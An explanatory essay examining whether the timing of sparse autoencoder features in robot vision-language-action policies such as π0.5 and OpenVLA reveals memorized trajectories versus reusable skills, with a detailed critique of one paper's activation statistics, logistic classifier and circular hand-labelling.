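# Does the timing of an agent's internal activity show whether it has memorized a trajectory or learned a reusable skill?

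## Agents, episodes, internal features and memorized behaviour

Some researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks, examine networks that control robots. They extract features, which are internal signals that rise and fall as the robot works, and sort them by when each one is active during a task. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature, F1129, that switches on when the gripper takes hold of an object and again when it puts the object down, so it comes on twice in a task with one object and four times in a task with two. A contrasting, hypothetical feature would come on in the first frame of one particular kitchen scene, stay on until the task ends and never fire anywhere else. Swann and colleagues take short bursts at recognizable events as a sign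 of a general ability, such as grasping, and long unbroken activity as a sign that the network has memorized a piece of its training data.

Written out as an argument, the inference looks like this:

1. A reusable skill comes into play at particular moments of a task, so a feature that carries the skill is active around those moments and off in between.
2. A memorized episode belongs to one scene, which looks much the same from start to finish, so a feature that carries the memory stays on for most of the episode.
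3. Little else inside the network produces either pattern.
4. Therefore the timing of a feature's activity shows whether it carries a skill or a memory.

Swann and colleagues do not set the argument out in these steps, and their sorting procedure also uses how many episodes a feature appears in and how strongly it fires. The argument depends mostly on the claim that little else produces these patterns, because premises 1 and 2 go from the kind of feature to its timing, while anyone who uses timing as a test has to infer the kind of feature from the timing. But a feature for "the gripper is holding something" would stay on for as long as the gripper held something, however general the network's understanding of holding might be.

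Timing alone does not show that a network full of memorized features will fail outside its training conditions. That conclusion also requires a premise about how features govern behaviour.

### From a robot's network to a list of features

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. The agents here are mostly robot arms with cameras. An agent's policy is the trained network that maps its observations to actions. An episode is one attempt at a task, from the starting arrangement of objects to the goal or a time limit. A recording of an episode consists of timesteps, each with camera images and a movement command.

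In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of the field, Kadam and Parsa (2026) found that most robot policies of the type discussed here work from the current images, the instruction and the arm's current position, with no record of earlier timesteps. In a policy without memory, a feature can stay active over many timesteps only if something in the current input keeps activating it. Obvious candidates are a kitchen that fills the camera image throughout the episode and an instruction that never changes.

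At every timestep, each layer of the network outputs a long list of numbers, called activations, for each patch of the image and each word of the instruction. Interpreting these one artificial neuron at a time works badly, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) calls this polysemanticity and names superposition as one suspected cause. On that hypothesis, a network represents more things than it has neurons by giving each one a direction, which is a fixed mixture of many neurons, instead of its own neuron.

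A sparse autoencoder is a second network that recovers such directions. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a learned list:

x ≈ b + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₘuₘ

Here x is the activation, b a constant offset, each u a direction in the list, and each α the strength of that direction at that moment. Training brings the sum close to the original activation while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. Nobody specifies in advance what the directions should represent. Each learned direction is a feature, and it fires when its strength rises above zero.

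Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, illustrate the idea with a toy list of six features for a robot picking up a bowl. While the arm is still moving down, the six strengths are 0.8, 0, 1.2, 0, 0 and 0.5. The active entries stand for "arm approaching the bowl", "gripper closing next" and "arm going down next", while the entry for "gripper near the bowl" is zero. Someone who knows what the entries stand for can see that the gripper is about to close too soon.

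Real feature lists are longer. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) popularized the method in *Towards Monosemanticity*, where they extracted more than 4,000 features from a 512-neuron layer of a one-layer language model. For the robot layer they discuss most, Swann and colleagues used a list of 2,048 features, with at most 100 active at once. Before training the autoencoder, they averaged the activations of all image patches and words into a single list of numbers per timestep, which is unusual outside robotics. This gives each feature one strength per timestep, which makes timing easier to measure but blends the scene and the instruction together.

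A feature does not necessarily match a single human concept. On their project page, Swann and colleagues treat the match as something to check case by case. One check is to look at the moments when the feature is most active. The other is steering, which means adding the feature to the network while it runs and watching how the robot's behaviour changes.

The reverse problem, in which one quantity is spread over many features, also affects timing. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) shows that when a smoothly varying quantity traces a curve inside the network, a sparse autoencoder tends to cover the curve with many features, each responsible for a short stretch. The gripper's position is such a quantity. As the arm sweeps across the table, these features would probably fire briefly one after another, even though no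 grasp or other event has taken place. Some short bursts may therefore come from how the autoencoder divides a continuous movement.

### The policies and the recordings

Swann and colleagues examined vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA starts as a model trained on images and text from the web. Further training on robot recordings turns it into a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Their main example is π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, and they used the open-source OpenVLA for comparison.

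The recordings come from two collections, LIBERO and DROID, and DROID is much more varied. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) is a simulated benchmark of 130 household tasks, some in kitchens, with 50 human demonstrations of each. The portion used for the π0.5 results has 1,693 episodes and 40 tasks but only about 20 visual settings, because many tasks share a scene. *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) contains 76,000 demonstrations, about 350 hours, recorded on real robot arms across 564 scenes in 52 buildings. Its reported total of 86 tasks is a count of distinct verbs, but the 2,000 DROID episodes that Swann and colleagues sampled contain 1,545 different instructions.

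Episodes average about 162 timesteps in the LIBERO recordings and about 284 in the DROID sample, or roughly 19 seconds at DROID's 15 commands a second. The DROID episodes also vary much more in length. A two-second grasp fills a larger share of a short episode than of a long one, so what counts as "most of the episode" depends on the episode's length.

### Memorized features, memorized trajectories and brittle policies

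Memorization and skill are easiest to define by behaviour. A memorized trajectory is a sequence of movements from training that the policy repeats even when the situation no longer calls for it. When Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, removed a bottle of salad dressing from a scene, the arm still reached for the spot where the bottle usually stood and grasped at nothing. A reusable skill still works in new scenes and new combinations with other skills. A policy in the same study could place a bowl on a stove and turn the stove on when given each task separately, but it failed when one instruction asked for both. This is evidence against reusable skills, though the policy may have failed at combining the two actions rather than at either one.

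Both definitions concern what a policy would do if circumstances changed. If nothing changes, a replayed grasp and a skilled grasp look the same, and both end with the object in the gripper.

Swann and colleagues define a memorized feature differently, as one tuned to a specific episode, visual scene or narrow variant of a task. They applied this label to some features by hand after looking through the recordings, then used a statistical classifier to apply it to thousands more. The label is based on where and when a feature fires on training data, not on any test in which the robot replayed something. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the large share of memorized features in these results comes from averaging over image patches and words and from naming features by hand.

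A memorized feature, a memorized trajectory and a policy that generalizes badly are three different things. A feature is a direction in the network's activations. A feature that is active only in one kitchen may only identify that kitchen. The policy might use it to replay an old movement or to judge the height of the counter, or it might not use it at all.

The trajectory is a piece of behaviour, and any kind of feature can be active during it. If the arm repeats a memorized movement to the wrong place and closes its gripper there, a general grasping feature could still fire at the expected time.

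Bad generalization means a low success rate in new situations, and replay is only one possible cause. *LTM* (2026) describes a real robot that had to remove a requested number of objects from a box. The policy π0.5, which had no memory of what it had already done, succeeded in about 11 percent of trials. It tended to keep removing objects until about as many were left in the box as had usually remained during data collection. The robot could pick up objects well enough but had no way to tell when to stop. A version of the policy with memory succeeded in 82.5 percent of trials.

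A policy can also fail at a task while retaining the ability the task requires. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the positions of the requested object and another object. The part of π0.5's processing that links an object's name to a region of the image followed the object to its new position, but the arm usually went to the old position and reached the right object in only 42 of 200 episodes. Blocking the more direct route from the instruction to the movement made correct reaches more frequent. The policy could find the object, but a learned association between the instruction and a place usually determined where the arm went. A count of general features might have overstated how good this policy was.

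### Timing within an episode, spread across episodes

Timing and spread are also easy to confuse. Timing is how often a feature switches on within a single episode and how long it stays on each time. Spread is how widely the feature appears across the whole collection of episodes. Its simplest measure is episode coverage, the fraction of all episodes in which the feature fires at least once. Swann and colleagues consider both when they label features by hand, picking candidates by their timing in one episode and then searching the other episodes for the same feature.

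In the kitchen example the two measurements agree, since the imagined feature is on throughout its episode and absent from all other scenes. Its absence from other scenes is what makes memorization plausible. Without it, a feature that stays on from start to finish could represent something as general as "there is a table in view". Swann and colleagues report a real example, a DROID feature for grasping lids that is on for 99 percent of the episode on average, yet responds to pot lids and paper cup lids in different scenes. Conversely, a feature could fire for half a second at one grasp in one training episode and nowhere else. Its timing would then suggest a skill, even though its confinement to a single episode would suggest memorization.

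Spread can also be misleading when many episodes share a scene. In one part of LIBERO, all ten tasks take place in the same base scene, and they supply 454 of the 1,693 episodes. A feature that responded only to that scene would still have an episode coverage of 27 percent.

### What a valid timing test would be good for

Researchers usually find out whether a robot policy is brittle by running it, but standard benchmarks have become a poor test of this. Kadam and Parsa note that recent models score between 97 and 99 percent on LIBERO, while some policies that score above 90 percent drop to zero when the objects are moved slightly. Trials on real robots are slow and hard to compare between laboratories.

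Researchers can measure the timing of features from existing recordings by feeding the training episodes through the network. According to the project page, this lets them judge generality "without ever running a single rollout", or live attempt at a task. Swann and colleagues suggest using such measurements during training, as an early warning that a policy is becoming brittle, and later in a monitor that alerts users when a robot falls back on a memorized trajectory. They add that the use during training still needs more rigorous evaluation.

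A memorized trajectory and a reusable skill produce different behaviour only in changed situations, which training recordings don't contain. The timing of internal activity on those recordings is therefore at best an indirect sign of which one the agent has learned. Testing how reliable that sign is requires running the policies in altered scenes and comparing the timing with how they behave.

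## Four activation statistics and the classifier built on them

Short bursts and long activity look different on a plot, but Swann and colleagues had thousands of features to sort. They summarized each feature in four numbers, labelled 30 features by hand for each dataset, and fitted a formula that predicts the label from the numbers. The result depends on the policy and also on how they recorded the activations and trained the autoencoders.

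### Recording the activations

π0.5 has two parts. PaliGemma, a vision-language model with 18 layers, processes the camera images and the instruction. A smaller network called the action expert, also with 18 layers, reads PaliGemma's internal state and produces a plan of 50 movements by starting from random noise and refining it in ten steps. Swann and colleagues recorded layers 0, 5, 11 and 17 of each part. OpenVLA has no separate action expert. A single language model, Llama 2, handles both perception and movement, and the recordings cover five of its 32 layers (0, 8, 16, 24 and 31). The named features below all come from layer 5 of PaliGemma.

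At each timestep PaliGemma receives 768 image tokens, one per patch, and typically about 21 text tokens. The average weights every token equally, so the instruction contributes only about 3 percent of it. Swann and colleagues say they averaged over tokens because a timestep, which pairs one observation with one action, is a natural unit for studying a robot, and because storing every token separately for the DROID sample would have taken about 3.5 terabytes for a single layer.

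They also trained some autoencoders on individual text tokens, reducing each camera image to one vector, and found the resulting features harder to interpret. Such features can still affect behaviour. In *Editing the Goal*, Perales Valdes and Garg (2026) replaced the features of one goal word in π0.5 with those of another and changed what the robot set out to do in 15 of 20 trials.

Averaging can also remove information the policy needs. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained autoencoders on π0.5's action tokens, which carry the 50 planned movements, and wrote the reconstructions back into the network while the robot worked. When they averaged over the 50 tokens, the success rate fell from 89.9 to 3.3 percent, even though the reconstruction captured more than 95 percent of the variance. They found that the average no longer distinguished approaching an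 object from handling it or finishing the task. This result does not carry over directly to layer 5 of PaliGemma, where the tokens are image patches and words, and several averaged features do follow the phases of a task. Still, a list of averaged features can look nearly complete and lack information the policy needs.

### How the autoencoder switches features on and off

The autoencoders use a rule called TopK, which keeps the 100 strongest features at each timestep and sets the rest to zero. A feature can therefore switch off because it weakened or because other features grew stronger, and its recorded activation is zero in both cases.

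TopK also links a feature's duration to its spread across episodes. If 100 of 2,048 features are on at every timestep, the average feature is on for 4.9 percent of all timesteps. If every feature stayed on for the whole of each episode in which it appeared, the average feature could appear in only about 5 percent of episodes. If features were on for a tenth of each such episode, the average feature could appear in 49 percent. Individual features can differ widely from these averages, but features that stay on longer would tend to appear in fewer episodes even in a network that had memorized nothing.

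The number of features matters too. Swann and colleagues chose 2,048, the same as the width of the PaliGemma layers, because longer lists contained many more features that never fired. This gives about one feature per episode in either collection. Because neighbouring timesteps look alike and the autoencoder passed through the data 100 times, it could have learned a feature for a single episode whether or not the policy treats that episode specially. Measuring the features on episodes the autoencoder wasn't trained on would help show whether such features reflect the policy or only the autoencoder's training.

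The DROID sample also covers less than 3 percent of the roughly 75,000 episodes the policy trained on. If the sample is representative, a feature that fires in 10 of the 2,000 sampled episodes would fire in about 375 of the full set. Such a feature may be narrow, but it would not be a memory of a single demonstration.

### Do the features correspond to anything?

To estimate how many features people can interpret, Swann and colleagues drew 20 at random from each of six layers. They counted a feature as interpretable if its activity consistently matched an identifiable movement event or visual state, both within and across episodes. Of the 120 features, 95 (79 percent) were interpretable. The highest count was 18 of 20, for layer 5 of PaliGemma on LIBERO. The lowest was 14 of 20, for layer 11 on DROID and for layer 24 of OpenVLA. With only 20 features per layer, differences of this size could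 easily be due to chance.

The category of interpretable features is broader than that of general features. A feature that marks one particular kitchen passes the interpretability test because the kitchen is an identifiable visual state. Nearly all of a layer's features can therefore be interpretable even when nearly all of them are labeled "memorized".

An autoencoder starts training from random numbers, and a different start can produce different features. Swann and colleagues repeated the training on the LIBERO layer 5 activations with several random starts (seven according to their text, six according to the figure caption). They plotted the top five features for one episode and found similar activity over time in each run, so those features are unlikely to be accidents of a single training run. The test provides little evidence about the other two thousand features, many of which are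 weaker and rarer. It also cannot rule out features that come from the choice of episodes, because every run used the same ones.

Another comparison used SigLIP, an image encoder that had not been trained on robot data. Features from layer 0 of PaliGemma closely resembled SigLIP's, while the clearest and most interpretable features appeared in layers 5 and 11. SigLIP cannot have memorized robot trajectories, so where its features behave like those of layer 0, the camera images are enough to explain the timing. Swann and colleagues still include layer 0 in the totals of memorized features they report for several layers together.

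### The four statistics

For each feature, let N be the number of episodes in the collection and M the number in which the feature fires at least once. The four statistics are:

- **Episode coverage**, c = M / N.
- **Onset count**, ō = the number of onsets in an episode, averaged over the M episodes.
- **Mean peak activation**, ā = the highest activation in an episode, averaged over the M episodes.
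- **Relative run length**, ℓ̄ = the average length of the feature's active periods divided by the length of the episode, averaged over the M episodes.

An onset is a moment when the activation rises above a threshold of 0.1. A dip during a burst does not lead to a second onset unless the activation falls below that threshold.

Here is a made-up feature in an episode of 20 timesteps:

0, 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 1.0, 0.4, 0.7, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.6, 0.8, 0, 0, 0, 0

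The activation rises above the 0.1 threshold at the fifth timestep and again at the fifteenth, so the onset count is 2. The dip to 0.4 does not add an onset because it stays above the threshold. If the activity at the fifteenth and sixteenth timesteps had reached only 0.05, the onset count would have been 1. The peak activation is 1.0. The active periods last four and two timesteps, an average of three, and dividing by 20 gives a relative run length of 0.15.

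Episode coverage needs more than one episode. If the feature fires in nine of ten episodes, each time with the same values as above, its coverage is 0.9. The other three statistics stay the same because they are averages over those nine episodes.

Relative run length differs from the share of the episode during which the feature is on. In the example, that share is 6 out of 20, or 0.30, twice the relative run length. The gap grows with the number of bursts. A feature that switched on and off at every other timestep would be on for half the episode but have a relative run length of only 0.05. A grasping feature that flickers because of TopK would therefore have a higher onset count and a shorter run length than a steady one, and both differences make the general label more likely.

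### Labelling thirty features by hand

To label features by hand, Swann and colleagues start with one randomly chosen episode. They plot a layer's top 50 to 100 features as a heatmap, with one row per feature, aligned with the camera images. They then pick bursty features as candidates for the general label and sustained ones as candidates for the memorized label.

The labellers then search the whole dataset and retrieve ten diverse episodes where the candidate feature's activation peaks highest. A general feature should be about equally strong across several episodes and tasks. A memorized feature should be strong in one episode or a small group, and much weaker in the rest. The labellers also check that the feature keeps its bursty or sustained pattern in the new episodes.

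A feature's final label is "general" only if its bursts coincide with the same kind of event in the top episodes, the pattern reappears in further episodes, and the feature is common across the dataset. The label is "memorized" only if the feature's activity is sustained in the top episodes, those episodes come from at most two visual scenes, and the feature is rare in the dataset. Swann and colleagues left out features whose search results were ambiguous. A feature that fires in short bursts but only in one scene meets neither set of criteria, and neither does one that stays active throughout episodes from many scenes.

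This produced 15 general and 15 memorized features for each dataset, all from a single layer. These features come from the clear ends of what Swann and colleagues describe as a spectrum. One DROID feature, F322, is most active when the robot grasps chess pieces in a particular office, but it also responds, more weakly, to chess boards in unrelated scenes.

### From four numbers to one label

The classifier is a logistic regression. It multiplies each statistic by a coefficient, adds the results to a constant, and converts the sum z into a number between 0 and 1:

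z = β₀ + β₁ō + β₂c + β₃ā + β₄ℓ̄

P(general) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A feature counts as general if P is above 0.5, which happens when z is positive, and as memorized otherwise. Swann and colleagues fitted one set of coefficients for LIBERO and another for DROID. The table lists both sets alongside the made-up feature from above and a second one that switches on at the second timestep, stays on until the end, and appears in one episode out of ten.

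| Statistic | Bursty example | Sustained example | LIBERO coefficient | DROID coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | – | – | −4.20 | −1.78 |
| Onset count | 2 | 1 | 1.89 | 0.74 |
| Episode coverage | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.80 | 2.36 |
| Mean peak activation | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Relative run length | 0.15 | 0.95 | −0.36 | −1.04 |

With the LIBERO coefficients, the bursty example has z = −4.20 + 3.78 + 1.62 + 0.52 − 0.05 = 1.67, so P(general) is 0.84. The sustained example has z = −1.95, so P(general) is 0.12. The DROID coefficients give 0.88 for the bursty example and 0.19 for the sustained one.

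Both formulas sort the two examples as expected, but a different statistic contributes most in each. On LIBERO, the difference in onset count accounts for 52 percent of the gap in z between the examples, coverage for 40 percent and run length for only 8 percent. On DROID, coverage accounts for 55 percent, run length for 24 percent and onset count for 21 percent. Whether a feature stays on for most of the episode, the expected sign of memorization, therefore has very little influence on the LIBERO labels. Increasing run length from its minimum to its maximum lowers z by 0.36, while one additional onset raises it by 1.89.

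Swann and colleagues read the coefficients somewhat differently, concluding that onset count and coverage contribute about equally on LIBERO, because 1.89 is close to 1.80, and that coverage dominates on DROID, because its coefficient is 3.2 times that of onset count. They attribute the difference to DROID's diversity, since firing in most episodes is a stronger sign of generality when the episodes have little in common. The explanation is reasonable, but the coefficients apply to raw values on different scales. Coverage cannot exceed 1, but a feature can switch on many times, and with enough onsets a coefficient of 0.74 per onset can outweigh everything else.

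To test the classifier, Swann and colleagues left out one labelled feature at a time, fitted the formula to the other 29 and predicted the missing label. The prediction was correct for all 30 features on LIBERO and for 29 of 30 (96.7 percent) on DROID. A perfect score on 30 randomly sampled features would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 10 percent, but these features were not a random sample because the labelling excluded ambiguous cases. The labellers also consulted the statistics that the classifier uses, so the high accuracy mostly shows that the formula reproduces their criteria.

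P(general) works better as a score for ranking features than as a literal probability. The formula was fitted to labelled features, half of which are general, so it doesn't account for how rare general features are in the full lists, where they make up a few percent. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) later used all four statistics and added three more for its own classifier.

### The general features

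Four LIBERO features are examples of what the "general" label can cover. Each fires in more than 99 percent of episodes, regardless of the scene or object.

F1129, the feature for grasping and placing, scores 0.91. F1902 scores 0.89 and is active between the two onsets of F1129, while the arm carries the object. Its activation rises roughly linearly as the object approaches its destination, so it may also represent how close the destination is. F128 scores 0.92 and switches on before the grasp, when the gripper is above the object. It grows stronger as the object moves to the centre of the wrist camera's image, and sometimes returns after the object is down if the arm lines up vertically again. Steering experiments with F128 and F1902 support these interpretations.

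F445 responds when the arm nears the place where the task will end, mostly on the last object. It fires in nearly every episode but has the lowest score of the four, 0.58. The score is low because this event usually happens once per episode, which gives the feature few onsets.

The mix of tasks in the dataset is enough to approximately reproduce F1129's published score of 0.91. Suppose the 379 episodes of longer LIBERO tasks involve two objects each, the other 1,314 involve one, and there are two onsets per object. The average onset count would then be about 2.45. With full coverage, and ignoring the smaller contributions from peak activation and run length, the formula gives 0.90. The same calculation would give 0.80 if every task involved one object and 0.99 if every task involved two. The score rises with the number of objects the robot has to move, regardless of whether the policy learned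 grasping as a general skill.

A more extreme case in DROID is F158, which switches on at transitions between parts of a task and has the highest average onset count of any layer 5 feature in either dataset. In one episode the robot moves eight bottles, and F158 has 16 onsets. Each coincides with a bottle entering the wrist camera's view or with the target plate becoming visible during a grasp. That is two onsets per bottle, as expected if F158 marks the start and end of each transfer. This is good evidence that F158 follows events, because a signal tied only to the room would not be expected to repeat at those moments.

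Other general features stay active for longer than a brief burst. F586 (score 0.78), another DROID feature, becomes active when the gripper pinches something thin, such as the edge of a plate or a sugar packet, and stays active until the grasp ends. It is about half as strong for wider objects such as cans, which suggests that it also tracks how far the gripper is open. F399 (0.79) is active as the gripper closes and as it puts the object down, but not in between. It resembles F1129 but starts and stops less abruptly. F165 (0.83) is active when a target is visible between the gripper's open jaws. It sometimes fires before the task has properly begun, when the gripper passes over other objects.

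### How many features count as memorized

Applied to every feature that was ever active, the classifiers label nearly all of them memorized:

| Policy and recordings | Layers | Features | General | Memorized | Share memorized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | PaliGemma 5 | 2,044 | 32 | 2,012 | 98.43% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | PaliGemma 0, 5, 11, 17 | 7,175 | 188 | 6,987 | 97.37% |
| π0.5, DROID | PaliGemma 5 | 2,046 | 104 | 1,942 | 94.92% |
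| π0.5, DROID | PaliGemma 0, 5, 11, 17 | 6,649 | 719 | 5,930 | 89.19% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 8 | 1,775 | 8 | 1,767 | 99.55% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 0, 8, 16, 24, 31 | 9,389 | 42 | 9,347 | 99.55% |

Swann and colleagues describe the rows that combine several layers as averages, but the counts are totals, so a layer with more active features affects the share more. On DROID, 5 percent of the features in layer 5 are general. Subtracting layer 5 from the total gives 13 percent for the other three PaliGemma layers combined, so the choice of layer matters. The table leaves out the action expert.

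The absolute shares are sensitive to classification errors because there are so few general features. If just 2 percent of the 2,012 features labelled memorized in the first row were actually general, there would be 72 general features instead of 32. The shares also count every feature equally, regardless of how much the policy uses it. The four LIBERO features described above fire in almost every episode, while a memorized feature may fire in only a handful. Even so, at most 100 features can be active at any timestep, and only 32 are general, so whenever 100 are active, at least 68 of them are classified as memorized.

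Swann and colleagues recommend comparing the shares between models and datasets rather than taking any single one at face value. DROID is large for robotics, they note, but small next to the data used to train language models, and only moderately diverse, so a high share of narrow features is unsurprising. They consider the direction of the trend clear and definitive. The general share rises from OpenVLA on LIBERO-Goal to π0.5 on LIBERO, and again to π0.5 on DROID, and they attribute the rise to larger and more varied training data.

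Two inconsistencies in the paper affect these comparisons. One concerns the number of tasks in LIBERO. Swann and colleagues give it as 130 when they contrast LIBERO with DROID's 1,545 tasks, but their table of datasets and project page list 40. The full benchmark by Liu and colleagues has 130 tasks, but 90 of them are short tasks that the π0.5 training data leaves out. The recordings in the study have exactly as many episodes and timesteps as the copy of the benchmark data that the LeRobot software library distributes, which lists 40 tasks, so 40 is the right figure for the comparison. With this correction, the DROID sample has about 39 times as many distinct tasks as the LIBERO recordings, instead of 12 times, which strengthens the argument about diversity.

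The other inconsistency is harder to resolve. Swann and colleagues write that they used the version of OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO-Spatial, and they give its file name. But they also write that they collected activations on LIBERO-Goal because it matched the fine-tuning data. These statements contradict each other, because OpenVLA's developers released a separate version for each of four LIBERO suites, including one fine-tuned on LIBERO-Goal for 60,000 steps. The file name may be a mistake. If it is correct, the 99.55 percent figure comes from a policy processing recordings from a suite it was never fine-tuned on, so features specific to those recordings could not be memories of its fine-tuning episodes.

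Even with the right version of OpenVLA, both steps in the trend change something besides the training data. Between OpenVLA and π0.5 on LIBERO, the architecture also changes. Swann and colleagues applied the LIBERO formula to OpenVLA without refitting it. The formula uses raw activation strengths, which may be on a different scale in another network.

The formula differs between LIBERO and DROID. Take a feature that switches on once per episode in 70 percent of episodes, with a mean peak of 0.5 and a relative run length of 0.2. The LIBERO formula gives it a score of 0.30 and the DROID formula a score of 0.64, so a feature with these statistics counts as memorized in LIBERO and general in DROID. Using two formulas makes sense, because switching on in 70 percent of DROID's varied episodes is a much more demanding standard than switching on in 70 percent of LIBERO's repetitive ones. But the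 change from 98.43 to 94.92 percent then reflects both different features and a different standard. Comparing training checkpoints of one policy on the same recordings, as Swann and colleagues also do, avoids this problem because the formula stays fixed.

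## Why firing time and memorization can come apart

A feature's timing depends on how fast what it tracks changes during an episode. A grasp lasts a second or two, while the kitchen in the background stays the same throughout the episode. Whether the feature reflects memorization depends on how specific what it tracks is to particular training episodes. Both fast-changing and slow-changing things can be common or rare across training episodes.

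The published statistics also separate firing time from memorization, because onset count and relative run length are averages over only the episodes in which a feature fires. Suppose someone erased F1129, the feature for grasping and placing, from every LIBERO episode except one with two objects. Its coverage would drop from over 99 percent to 0.06 percent, but its generality score would rise from 0.91 to about 0.97. The score would rise because F1129 fires in four short bursts in that episode, which is more than its average number of onsets across the dataset.

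A memorized trajectory also may not produce sustained firing. A trajectory is a series of different movements, and a signal that never changes carries no information about which movement comes next. A policy could combine a constant signal for "this kitchen" with the arm's current position and look up the next movement from the two. It could also have a chain of brief features, each tied to one stage of the memorized movement, and every feature in the chain would look like a skill. Some neurons in songbirds fire in a similar way, in short bursts at fixed points of a well-rehearsed song.

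### One example of each combination

| | General | Memorized |
|---|---|---|
| Burst | The gripper closes on an object or lets it go, in any scene | The gripper closes at the spot where the soup can stood during training |
| Sustained | The current goal, the tool in the gripper, or dim lighting, in any scene | One particular kitchen is in view |

F1129 is a general burst, but a burst can also be memorized. If a robot's training demonstrations always have the soup can in the same place, one feature could fire when the gripper closes on a can and another when it closes at those coordinates. The two would fire at exactly the same moments in the training recordings, and their timing would differ only if someone moved the can.

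Robots sometimes act on such coordinates. Grant and colleagues recorded π0.5's internal activations on a real arm, moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres, and played the recorded activations back into the network. In all 50 trials the arm went to the old position, closed its gripper there and later let go, even when there was nothing to pick up. This shows that brief events such as a grasp or a release can be part of a replayed movement, so event-like timing doesn't rule out replay. The experiment replaced the activity of whole layers, so it doesn't identify any single feature as the cause. Grant and colleagues say the same problem affects steering, because an object and its training location vary together in every learned feature.

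Feature F1659, from one of Swann and colleagues' autoencoders trained on individual tokens, may be an example. Its strongest responses to the camera images all come from episodes with lids and pots, and they peak as the lid lands on the pot. The researchers call the feature memorized after inspecting it, but they report no test linking it to replay.

A general feature could stay active for a long time. When a robot wipes a table, a feature for "sponge in the gripper" would stay on from pickup until the end, in any kitchen. A feature for dim lighting would be on throughout every evening episode in every building, and a policy could use it to compensate for darker images. If a quarter of the DROID episodes took place in dim light, the DROID formula would give this feature a score of about 0.19 and label it memorized. Language models also have long-lasting features, some of which follow the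 topic of a passage.

The heuristic was designed for the remaining case, a feature that stays on throughout the episodes from one kitchen and never fires elsewhere.

### Why the two go together in robot recordings

Most robot recordings contain many general bursts and sustained scene-specific signals because of how people collect the data. Someone sets up a camera and a table, records a batch of demonstrations, and then moves on or changes the task. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) analysed 27 sub-datasets of Open X-Embodiment, a large pooled collection of robot recordings. They compared only the first image of each episode, since later frames usually differ little from it. They found little visual variety within each sub-dataset and hardly any overlap between sub-datasets.

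The background and camera angle differ between batches of episodes but stay constant within each episode. The events that all the batches share, such as approaching, grasping and releasing, have to happen one after another. So batch-specific features tend to change more slowly than shared ones.

Xing and colleagues also worked out how strongly an irrelevant factor, such as the viewpoint, can predict a relevant one, such as the object's position. For two equally large sub-datasets with no values in common, the normalized mutual information between the factors is

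I = 4 / (C + 4)

where C is the total variety of both factors within the two sub-datasets, measured in bits of entropy. The result is 1 when one factor fully determines the other and 0 when they are unrelated. With one viewpoint and one position per sub-dataset, C is 0 and I is 1, so a policy that recognizes the viewpoint already knows where the object is. With 12 bits of variety, I falls to 0.25.

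Policies do learn such shortcuts. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on data that paired one viewpoint with one instruction and a second viewpoint with another. When they gave the robot the second instruction from the first viewpoint, it carried out the first instruction. A viewpoint feature in that policy would be active all the time, and it could well contribute to memorized behaviour. This is the best reason to expect the heuristic to work on ordinary robot data.

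But the correlation comes from the data and would disappear if the episodes were recorded differently, even if the policy were the same. The kitchen feature would fire briefly if a mobile robot drove through a familiar kitchen for ten seconds of a long episode. If people dimmed and brightened the lights during an episode, the lighting feature would switch on and off.

### Labels that already depend on timing

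Since the correlation depends on the data, its strength has to be measured. The classifier's accuracy of 97 to 100 percent doesn't measure it, because the labelling rule required bursts for the general label and sustained firing for the memorized one. The rule excluded memorized features that fire in bursts and general features with sustained firing, so timing and label matched perfectly in the sample of 30 before anyone fitted a formula.

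*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing* calls this kind of problem circular analysis, or "double dipping", in which researchers use the same data to select or define their groups and to test for a difference between them. The negative coefficient on relative run length is circular in the same way. The labelling rule would have produced a negative relationship whether or not sustained activity is characteristic of memorized features, so the coefficient cannot confirm that it is, although Swann and colleagues say it does.

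The labels do contain some independent information, because the labellers also compared events and scenes on video, and these comparisons are not direct inputs to the classifier. A fair test of timing would keep these checks, drop the requirements about bursts and sustained firing, and label a random sample of features without showing the labellers when each one was active. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) moves toward such a test by finding events from the arm's path alone, before looking at any feature. *Beyond Task Success* again trains its classifier on hand-audited features.

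The sample is also small. On LIBERO the classifier recognized all 15 general features, but a classifier that misses 18 percent of such features would do the same about one time in twenty. The same limit applies to the 15 memorized features. On DROID, where the classifier got one feature wrong, the error rate for that feature's group could be as high as 28 percent. Since the labellers excluded ambiguous features, the error rate on the full list could be even higher.

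### What the coefficients do with the four combinations

The table uses the published coefficients to score four made-up features of the kind the labelling left out. Each feature's activation peaks just above 0.1, the minimum that counts as an onset, and each burst lasts 5 percent of the episode. A score above 0.5 means "general".

| Feature | Onset count | Episode coverage | Relative run length | LIBERO score | DROID score |
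|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One burst in every episode | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| Three bursts in a single episode | 3 | almost 0 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| On throughout every episode | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| On throughout a single episode | 1 | almost 0 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

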